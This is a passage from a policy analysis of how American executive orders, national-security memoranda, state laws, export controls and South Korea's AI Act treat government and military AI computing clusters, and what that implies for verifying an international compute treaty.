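Critics had objected to this arrangement before the memorandum existed. The article in Just Security, by two participants in a Senate forum on AI and national security, called it a "two-tiered approach". Civilian agencies would have to assess the effects of their AI, test it in real conditions, have it independently evaluated and offer recourse to people it harmed, but security agencies would not, even when their systems directly affected people in the United States. One of the article's examples was the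 Automated Targeting System, whose secret algorithms the Department of Homeland Security uses to select travellers for closer scrutiny.

The paper accepted narrow modifications to the rules where a specific security need justified them, provided that the government made the modifications public. It also called for Congress to create an independent oversight body modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes.

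The Biden administration's separate rules for national-security AI, set out under NSM-25, still imposed some limits. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the memorandum came with a framework that banned certain uses of AI, such as removing human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework also identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing their risks.

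The reply is valid but limited, because the framework left enforcement to the agencies and the White House. It also governed how agencies used AI, and did not require reports on training runs and clusters like those Order 14110 required from companies. Trump rescinded the limits after about nineteen months. Another government would have had no say in that decision, so treaty negotiators have reason to put little weight on a state's internal rules.

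### Voluntary testing under Order 14409

Trump's main order on frontier models is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It requires officials to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

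A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence or approval for new models.

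| | Order 14110 (revoked) | Order 14409 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Operations used in training, or speed of a cluster | Performance on a classified cyber test |
| Who receives information | Commerce Department | NSA and other agencies |
| When | During planning and training | During development if the developer wishes, with access before release |
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No |
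| Are clusters included? | Yes | No |

Order 14409 is a step back for compute monitoring. An outside body can check a FLOP threshold from the number of chips and how long they run, but it cannot check whether a model has passed a test that the NSA keeps secret. The order may still identify dangerous models better than a FLOP threshold would, since it measures what they can do, but it provides no information about where the chips are.

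The order also mentions national security systems, as defined in title 44. It directs the committee responsible for those systems to prioritise their defence against cyberattack within 30 days, and gives the Pentagon a similar instruction for its own information systems. It sets up no procedure for testing a model that a security agency trains for itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed voluntarily in 2024 to let a federal centre test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. It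 also warns that Order 14409 could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

The White House was due to finish the new framework by 1 August. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

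The framework remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most for a treaty. If the framework does prevent such sharing, an American company could not let an international body test a covered model without the administration's agreement.

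Conner's full title calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, although the order disclaims licensing. Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to restrict access to an Anthropic model, which showed that it did not depend on voluntary cooperation. The government can apparently act quickly against a private model that worries it, but the process does not cover the government's own models.

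### NSPM-11 and control over military AI

Three days after Order 14409, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25. It now governs AI in the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that develops or uses national security systems or otherwise has a security role.

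Section 2(c) is the provision most relevant to outside monitoring. It orders the security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary is able to disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions, prevent its use, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

Section 2(c) followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. He sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The drafters were therefore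 probably thinking of a vendor that might switch off its model, not of international inspectors.

Its wording could still affect a treaty. A regime that only monitors would seem compatible with it, because an inspector who counts chips, reads a log or installs a camera does not gain the ability to disable anything. A device that stops chips from working when a licence expires, as some treaty drafts propose, would let whoever issues the licences disable them. If American forces depended on those chips, the device would conflict with section 2(c).

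Some measures fall between these cases because they only observe but require a change to the equipment. For example, a chip manufacturer might have to install new firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, so that the chip records its own workload. If this counted as a material modification of a military system, the government would have to know about it and approve it. Monitoring would still be allowed with that approval, which a government that had ratified the treaty could give.

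It is also unclear whether a treaty body would count as a "commercial entity or adversary". An international inspectorate is not a company, but it might employ nationals of rival states or act on those states' votes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes the provision more broadly, as covering any entity, "commercial or otherwise", that could interfere with a system without prior approval. This wording would cover a treaty body, but a fact sheet does not change the text of the memorandum.

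The clause protects AI systems that personnel already depend on. In the example cluster, nobody depends on the model during its 90 days of training, so a treaty that paused the run would not obviously disable a system in use. The argument would fail if the same chips were also running a finished model for military analysts. Commanders might then object to any mechanism that could stop the chips, since it could not easily pause the training without also stopping the analysts' model.

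These requirements would probably reach contractors through their contracts. Mondaq's legal briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* predicts that agencies will write the memorandum's policies into contracts. Under section 3(b), agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate those policies. An agency can make exceptions lasting up to a year, but its head must report each exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. A contractor that admitted foreign inspectors could therefore lose its government customer even if no statute forbade the visit.

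*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as a response to the agencies' dependence on computers built by cloud companies and models built by private laboratories. He notes that the Biden administration had routed testing through a civilian standards body and pressed for shared international norms. NSPM-11 brings testing inside the security agencies, so an international body would have to seek test results from agencies that normally work in secret.

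Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change between the two presidents' memoranda. Both make commanders and officials responsible for AI, and he considers human responsibility the right basis for governing it. He questions whether the current White House will respect the checks this requires. EPIC is more critical, arguing that NSPM-11 refers to civil liberties but gives agencies little information on how to protect them. The difference matters less to foreign states than to Americans, because both memoranda keep supervision inside the US government.

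### The annex, the computing roadmap and foreign hardware

NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues within 90 days. The annex could contain strict limits on training runs, or permissions broader than any in the public text. Other governments cannot reliably tell which, so they cannot infer from the public memorandum how the Pentagon governs its compute. A treaty would have to require its own declarations, and American negotiators would need to check whether these were compatible with rules they could not discuss openly.

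Section 4(b) gave senior officials 90 days to develop a roadmap for access to advanced computing across the security agencies. The roadmap should include new AI computing facilities with high security requirements and a test range for national-security uses, if Congress provides the money. Scher and colleagues thought governments might eventually build large secret AI facilities. The roadmap commits the government to planning large secure facilities, though it does not prove that a secret one exists.

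This could make a government exemption more significant. If the security agencies mainly rent machines from cloud companies, a treaty that monitored those companies would at least count the hardware. If the agencies came to own large facilities, the same treaty would miss more of their hardware. The memorandum describes facilities for AI systems "operating at scale", which suggests inference more than training. But the chips can do both, and section 2(b) allows agencies to develop AI internally when commercial products would not suit them.

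Much of the military's AI currently comes from companies. The White House fact sheet mentions agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their products on the Pentagon's classified networks. Monitors could observe the original training of such a model at a company's data centre without entering a classified site, but they would not see later fine-tuning on secret data. A treaty focused on the largest training runs would therefore lose less from a military exemption today than it would if agencies trained large models themselves.

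Section 4(e) of the memorandum directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies that threaten American security or competitiveness. The memorandum defines these technologies to include chips, servers, accelerators, networking and cloud services. The State Department must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies where appropriate. The rules for some of the United States' own AI hardware are in a classified annex.

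How Washington would respond to a treaty remains uncertain. Good intelligence might make inspections seem unnecessary, particularly if accepting them meant opening American sites. It could also make an agreement easier to verify, since analysts could compare a foreign declaration with what they already knew and ask inspectors to investigate any mismatch. Inspectors would still need some on-site access to establish what the chips were computing.

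NSPM-11's requirements for the AI that agencies adopt serve commanders, but they could also produce records that inspectors would want, such as evidence of which model was running. The memorandum requires this AI to be controllable, which it defines to include the ability to monitor a system's operation and correct it. Another provision calls for standard methods of testing and verification. If agencies had such records, the obstacle to sharing them would be secrecy more than a lack of data.

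The deadlines for most of this work have passed. The 90-day tasks, which included the annex, the roadmap and a policy on AI in national security systems, were due on 3 September. The policy is supposed to contain reporting requirements and match the civilian rules in M-25-21 where appropriate. The 120-day tasks, which included a joint strategy for managing AI risk, were due on 3 October. The administration does not appear to have said that it has completed them. Officials may have finished some of the documents without publishing them, as they did with the framework under Order 14409.

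### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary.

According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor will assess the controls, and a board committee will receive reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

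The accord covers training, whereas Order 14409 provides for access only to models approaching release. An auditor who examined a company's controls during training would probably learn something about the run itself. But the accord sets no penalties and does not establish who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. Although Nvidia signed the accord, it does not create a chip register, because its commitments concern models and not the hardware that Nvidia sells.

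Trump signed the accord, but the four measures apply to the companies. Security agencies did not promise, as the companies did, to admit an auditor. If a signatory supplied the Pentagon, its commitments could also be in tension with section 2(c) of NSPM-11. Even if its board wanted to correct a fault in a deployed model, the company could not make a material change without the government's knowledge and approval.

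On the same day, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. NSPM-11 relies on a statutory definition of AI, which an executive order cannot amend, but a different definition in future rules could change which systems those rules cover.

### State laws and bills in Congress

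California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), all three require companies to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, publish information about specific models, and report serious safety incidents. Illinois also requires audits, which the audited company pays for.

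California's Senate Bill 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government body. The contractor in the example could rely on this exception if its Pentagon contract classified information that the statute required it to publish. Because the conflict must be strict, the contractor would have to show that it could not comply with both the contract and the statute. Having a military customer would not by itself excuse it from publishing its general safety framework.

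The Pentagon does not need an exception in a state law, because under the US Constitution a state cannot directly regulate the federal government unless Congress allows it. The absence of federal agencies from these laws therefore resembles the EU's competence clause, and is weak evidence of what the United States would accept in a treaty. The contract exception is slightly better evidence, because California could have required more from private contractors and chose not to.

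Even full coverage would reveal little about compute. Bullock calls California's law "light-touch", and xAI complies with it by publishing a framework that only briefly describes its practices. None of the duties he describes requires a company to declare where its chips are or announce a training run in advance.

At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have written a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, but as of July 2026 they had not formally introduced it. According to Bullock, it would require frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks and model information, and to report incidents. CAISI would license independent auditors to evaluate whether companies' precautions were adequate. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the published documents, which would address the weakness that xAI's framework illustrates.

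The auditors would have access to company records, and CAISI could penalise a company that refused access. Bullock finds it less clear what would happen if an auditor found the precautions inadequate. Licensed auditors outside the company's control would give a foreign observer some assurance, although they would evaluate the company's risk management, not how much compute it holds. The draft also directs agencies to form alliances with friendly governments on research and technical standards, which is a different kind of cooperation from mutual inspection.

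For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which it defines to include training. If Congress passed it in this form, only the federal government could require companies to register training runs during that time. Bullock supports the federal framework but opposes the draft as written because it displaces state law too broadly.

### The federal data-centre inventory

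Congress has included defence computing in a register before. The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 (FITARA) required major federal agencies to give OMB a yearly inventory of their data centres, including those that others ran for them. Congress wanted agencies to save money by closing or combining sites.

FITARA allowed the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to waive these requirements for a national security system if they judged that the waiver served national security. Within 30 days, the official had to send congressional committees a statement describing the waiver and the reasons for it. Members of Congress would then know about the exception, even if OMB never received the details.

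Under FITARA, a defence site had to be listed in the inventory unless a senior official decided otherwise and explained why. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, by contrast, exempts defence sites automatically. A treaty could copy FITARA's approach by making states declare the number of sites they withheld, though it would need to limit that number.

FITARA is modest evidence for that possibility, because OMB and the Pentagon belong to the same government and a list used to close surplus server rooms reveals less than a log of training runs. Congress also rewrote the data-centre provisions in late 2023, so the original waiver is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to the Pentagon's current filing duties. Still, it shows that American lawmakers have not always treated secrecy as the default for military computing.

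### The example cluster under American rules

The table applies these rules to the example cluster, with the Department of Defense as the defence ministry.

| American rule | Company selling its model | Contractor working only for the Pentagon | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and the proposed Commerce rule (never final; order revoked in 2025) | Reports the cluster, and the run before it begins | Reports in the same way | Almost certainly does not report |
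| Order 14409 | May offer the model for testing before release | May offer the model, but may never plan a release | No procedure for its own models |
| NSPM-11 | Affected if it supplies a system to security agencies | Bound through its contract | Bound directly, including by the classified annex |
| White House Accord | Accepts an external auditor if it signed | Accepts an external auditor if it signed | No commitment |
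| California's SB 53 | Publishes a safety framework if large enough | Same, except where a federal contract strictly conflicts | The state cannot regulate it |
| FITARA inventory, as enacted in 2014 | Not included | Included if run on the Pentagon's behalf, unless an official grants a waiver | Included, unless an official grants a waiver |

The contractor's position has changed most since 2025. Order 14110 would have required it to report as a private company, whatever it was computing for the Pentagon. NSPM-11 treats it as a supplier whose systems the government must control. The Pentagon can demand information about the cluster through the contract, but that information stays within the security agencies.

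No federal AI order now in force requires any of the three owners to declare the cluster or announce the 90-day run. A treaty that required such declarations would therefore need new domestic rules for American companies and the Pentagon. The revoked order provides tested thresholds for the companies, but the United States has no comparable public model for reporting a military training run.

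## United States export rules for chips and models

The US government has long used the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to control where American chips go once they leave the country. The regulations cover civilian goods and goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. At times BIS has required foreign data centres to meet security standards, keep records and admit American officials, which is close to what a compute treaty would require. The EAR impose no comparable requirements on chips that American agencies keep in the United States.

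### How the licence requirement works

The legal basis for the EAR is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, explains that the act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Selling an H100 to a buyer in Ohio is none of these, so it needs no licence.

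Whether a chip export needs a licence depends on the chip's destination, buyer and use. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to send the chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

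The end-use test concerns what the buyer will do with the chips. In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers about cloud providers that train models for companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS treats such training as a warning sign of use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A military purpose therefore brings an adversary's chips under closer control, whereas it removes duties under the EU AI Act.

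A licence can also carry conditions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal for some chips bound for China with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

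### Licence exception GOV

A licence exception allows a shipment that would otherwise need a licence. The exception for governments, called GOV, is section 740.11 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Paragraph (b) covers the US government, including "all civilian and military departments". It offers several routes that could apply to AI chips:

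- An agency may send or receive items solely for its official use. Contractors' support staff share this route only if they work in a government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision.
- A company may ship items solely for an agency's use if it has a contract with the agency and the recipient is a US person.
- A company may ship microelectronics if its contract with an agency provides for the shipment.
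- Anyone may ship items on a written request or directive from the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy.

The exception is mainly entity-based, because it depends on the agency, not on whether the agency's work is military. It doesn't override other statutes. A company that ships on an agency's behalf must file an electronic export record citing GOV as its authority. That record would show that chips had left the country, but not what they were later used to compute.

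Paragraph (c) extends GOV to "cooperating governments", a listed group of mostly American allies, plus Singapore and Taiwan. The term includes their armed forces and NATO's agencies. The July 2026 version of eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* narrows this for advanced chips, leaving only paragraph (b) available when the chips are going to certain sensitive destinations. The Pentagon could therefore supply its own base in such a country without a licence, but an allied ministry could not use paragraph (c) to do the same.

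Most allied ministries don't need the exception at home, because their countries are outside the licence requirement. Singapore's defence ministry may now need it, because exporters have generally needed a licence to send advanced chips there since November 2026. Singapore counts as a cooperating government, so exporters might be able to supply the ministry without the licence they would need to supply a Singaporean company, unless the item exclusions in paragraph (c) or the November changes prevent it.

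GOV also covers international inspectors. Paragraph (a) allows exporters to send equipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear safeguards. Paragraph (d) allows them to send equipment to inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and allows foreign inspectors to learn controlled technology by looking at American equipment. It requires strict protection of business secrets and does not cover the export of samples that inspectors collect in the United States.

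An AI treaty would probably need a similar clause. A foreign inspector who examined servers or tested a model could receive controlled technology, and this may count as an export even if it happens inside the United States. American drafters solved this problem in paragraph (d) for a treaty the United States had already accepted, but that does not show that the United States would admit inspectors to a defence computing cluster.

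### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. It also introduced the first specific control on model weights, for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that the control did not cover openly available weights or closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

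Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, that could receive chips under a new exception. For many other countries, BIS would presume approval up to a national cap. Approved companies from the United States and partner countries could build data centres around the world under a single authorisation, but would have to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in those countries.

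Under the rule, American agencies kept their GOV exception, which covered the newly controlled weights as well as chips. Allied armed forces benefited mainly from their location, because the exception for the 18 partners depended on the country and did not single out military users. For example, a German ministry and a German company could both receive chips without a licence. The control on weights did not affect an American agency that trained a large model and kept it in the country, because it exported nothing.

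On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. GAO found a year later that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and that Commerce should have submitted its decision not to enforce it to Congress. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to rescind and replace parts of the original for White House review in February 2026, but withdrew it in March. The original rule was formally repealed in November 2026, so for 18 months the United States had a legal control on model weights but did not enforce it.

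### The rules since November 2026

The rule that repealed it, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule removed the weights control and the exception for partner countries. It also created a control on remote access to chips, aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries.

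Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 989 × 16, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

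The example cluster has about 160 times the threshold capacity. The revoked Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for American clusters at about 101,000 H100s, so the export rule applies to far smaller amounts of computing.

The rule also applies after the sale. Chips already in a foreign data centre can require a new authorisation if the operator starts renting them to a restricted company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters should record how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the operator will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that operators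 already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The destination test also changed, and exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary may add countries. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report monthly. Holland & Knight describes a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only entities preapproved by the US government.

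This use of the EAR may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

### What foreign data centres had to accept

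The November rule abolished the programme that offered the clearest model for inspections. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had opened an existing scheme to data centres in October 2024. BIS vetted a foreign operator once, and suppliers could then send it specified chips without applying for a licence each time.

In return, the operator gave up some control over its site. The application form in BIS regulations required it to keep records, use the chips only for authorised purposes and agree to "on-site reviews by U.S. Government officials". When judging an application, BIS could also consider whether officials needed to visit before approval. Export Compliance Daily (2024) listed further conditions that BIS could impose:

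- new physical and digital security requirements
- blocking access by people who worked for entities or countries of concern
- a ban on providing computing power above set thresholds to those entities or countries.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State all had to approve an operator, and the host government might have to give assurances. The guidelines in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* also required a record of meeting standards for physical, cyber and personnel security, or a credible plan to meet them.

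The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check how foreign buyers use American goods. If it cannot verify a buyer, it may put the buyer on its Unverified List, and federal regulations bar listed buyers from receiving goods under licence exceptions (eCFR). A foreign buyer that refuses a check can therefore lose access to chips.

A Pentagon data centre in Virginia is subject to none of these requirements under the EAR, and neither is a private one. The rules distinguish between home and abroad more than between government and business, so the contrast is weaker evidence of a refusal to restrict the military in particular than it may seem. License Exception GOV is stronger evidence because it exempts US agencies from licensing even when their chips go abroad.

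The foreign checks show that a government has written down what its inspectors would need at an AI data centre, including entry to the site and records of who uses the chips. Other governments are also starting to ask for declarations. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But BIS designed its conditions mainly to stop chips, or access to them, from reaching the wrong customers, not to establish what the chips had trained. The conditions also do not show how well any visit worked, so they do not prove that inspecting an AI data centre is workable.

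The checks could instead show only that the stronger party inspects the weaker. Foreign operators accept conditions because they want American chips, and they get no right to visit American data centres in return. This imbalance better explains why they consent. The inspection methods are no less useful as a result, but we cannot infer from the programme whether the United States would accept them at home.

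The United States has not used this leverage to inspect its allies' defence clusters, at least through these rules. The data-centre programme was for operators that wanted standing approval to buy chips, and paragraph (c) of GOV exempts many allied military purchases from licensing. This experience is therefore most relevant to commercial sites, where a treaty would face less resistance.

### Bills to verify where chips are

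The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require "location verification" for certain chips, according to the version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025. Companies would have to meet the requirement before exporting or reexporting a chip, or transferring it within a foreign country.

The duty would not apply to chips that stayed in the United States, whoever owned them, so government chips there need no express exemption. It is less clear whether the duty would cover chips at American military bases abroad, because the main duty is not limited to private owners. The Pentagon would have reason to seek an exemption, since a chip that reports its location could reveal a sensitive site.

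The mechanism need not be built into the chip. A draft that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in July 2025 would have accepted periodic audits at the buyer's site, certifications by American companies that kept control of their chips, or signals between a chip and a trusted server. The audits would resemble the visits that a treaty body might make, but the results would go to the American authorities.

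The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill. As of November, the Trump administration had discussed the chip security bill with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

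Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the measure in the final defence bill with few changes. Congress had not yet passed the bill, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, said the aim was to tag any chip that leaves the United States so that officials can tell which country it goes to.

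### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

The government does not need a specific rule on model weights to restrict a private model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Mondaq (2026) reports that the government acted after hearing that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

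Anthropic could not reliably distinguish Americans from foreign nationals, so it disabled access for everyone. On 26 June, the government allowed the company to give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and four days later the government lifted the controls on both models. Mondaq describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. It compares the order with BIS's "is informed" letters, which require a particular company to get a licence for a particular product.

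Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* had already argued that giving a foreign user access to a model can be an export, because the model's answers can contain controlled technology, and that the company providing the access is probably the exporter. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of military equipment, although the testers did not build anything to check the answers' accuracy.

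The order is good evidence that the government used existing powers to tighten control over private models. When Commerce issued it, the model-weight control was unenforced and the testing process under Order 14409 was voluntary. But the episode involved one company and lasted 18 days. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so the order may not show how the government would treat other developers.

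Under a similar order, a treaty body's testers who were foreign nationals could also lose access to an American model within hours unless the government authorised them. The order concerned access by foreigners, so it set no precedent for outside control of the government's own models. An agency whose American staff used an internal model in the United States would not be exporting anything.

### The example cluster at home and abroad

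Under the EAR, the cluster's location matters as much as its owner. The table compares a site in the United States with one in Malaysia, on the assumption that the November rule left GOV's provisions for American agencies unchanged.

| Situation | Company selling its model | Contractor working only for the Pentagon | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the United States | No export licence | No export licence | No export licence |
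| Chips in Malaysia | Monthly reports if it has US headquarters, otherwise a licence | May use GOV if it meets the contract conditions | May use GOV |
| More than about 760 of the Malaysian chips rented to a Chinese company | Licence | Licence | Unlikely to arise |
| Chip Security Act, in its August 2025 wording | Location checks on chips sent abroad | Same, unless another provision exempts them | Same, unless another provision exempts them |

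In the United States, none of the three owners would have to tell BIS about the chips or the 90-day run. In Malaysia, the company would have to report monthly or obtain a licence, but its duties would concern the chips and their users more than the training.

The contractor's use of GOV would depend on serving only the Pentagon. If it rented idle chips to a Malaysian bank after the 90 days, the chips would no longer be solely for an agency's use, and the contractor would have to check whether it needed a new authorisation. Moving the cluster abroad would also leave an export record in American government files, while running the same model in Virginia would not.

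## Exemptions in the AI laws of South Korea, Japan, Canada, China and Brazil

Legislators elsewhere have used the same basic forms of exemption as the EU and the United States, but have combined them differently. South Korea and Brazil base their exemptions on a system's purpose, as Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act does. Canada's government proposed an entity-based exemption in a bill that never became law. China's rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public, while Japan's AI law imposes so few duties that it hardly needs an exemption.

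### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, passed parliament in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4(2) exempts AI systems developed and deployed exclusively for national defence or security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The exemption covers only systems specified by presidential decree, a regulation that fills in the details of a statute.

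In the EU, an owner can decide for itself that a system is exclusively military, but in South Korea a system that serves only the army would seem to remain subject to the Act until the decree covers it. The South Korean clause therefore combines a purpose test with an official decision, which makes it more like a waiver.

National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan describes Article 4(2) as covering AI "developed or used solely" for defence or security, while Chambers and Partners' *A New Era for AI* has "developed and used exclusively". The Korean text joins the two verbs with a dot, which can mean either "or" or "and". If the army bought a commercial language model and used its copy only to plan exercises, that copy could qualify for the exemption under the "or" reading but not under the "and" reading, because the developer built the model for civilian customers as well.

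South Korea's government published a draft of the decree in November 2025. The draft let the head of the National Intelligence Service, the defence minister and the head of the national police designate exempt AI. The *Korea CSO Joint Statement* of December 2025, from fifteen trade unions and civil-society groups, described the draft and backed objections from the National Human Rights Commission, a state body. The commission considered the officials' power arbitrary and too broad. It wanted the exclusion restricted and each decision put before the National AI Strategy Committee.

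That committee's involvement would have required someone else in government to consider the case before an agency could exempt its own system. The review would not have been independent, because the committee sits under the president.

The role of the police differs notably from Europe, where the AI Act covers police work. South Korean police took over espionage investigations from the intelligence service in 2024, which may explain why the drafters included them. But the South Korean Act also treats some police AI as especially risky. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the Act, lists the analysis of fingerprints, faces and other biometric data for criminal investigations among the uses that can make a system "high-impact" and so subject to the Act's main duties on risk management and human oversight. Under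 the draft, the police chief could have exempted such a system from the Act by designating it as solely for national security.

The president signed the decree, number 36053, on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The final designation rules may differ from the draft, so the ministry's proposal of three officials may not be the current law. The government approved a revised decree in July. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists changes on matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups.

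APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital-rights organisations, count the defence and security exemption among the controversial parts of the Act. The critics are mainly concerned about harm to people, including violations of the right to life. The exemption could also hide computing clusters, though the critics did not raise this objection.

#### The compute threshold and inspections

The Act matters for compute monitoring because Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

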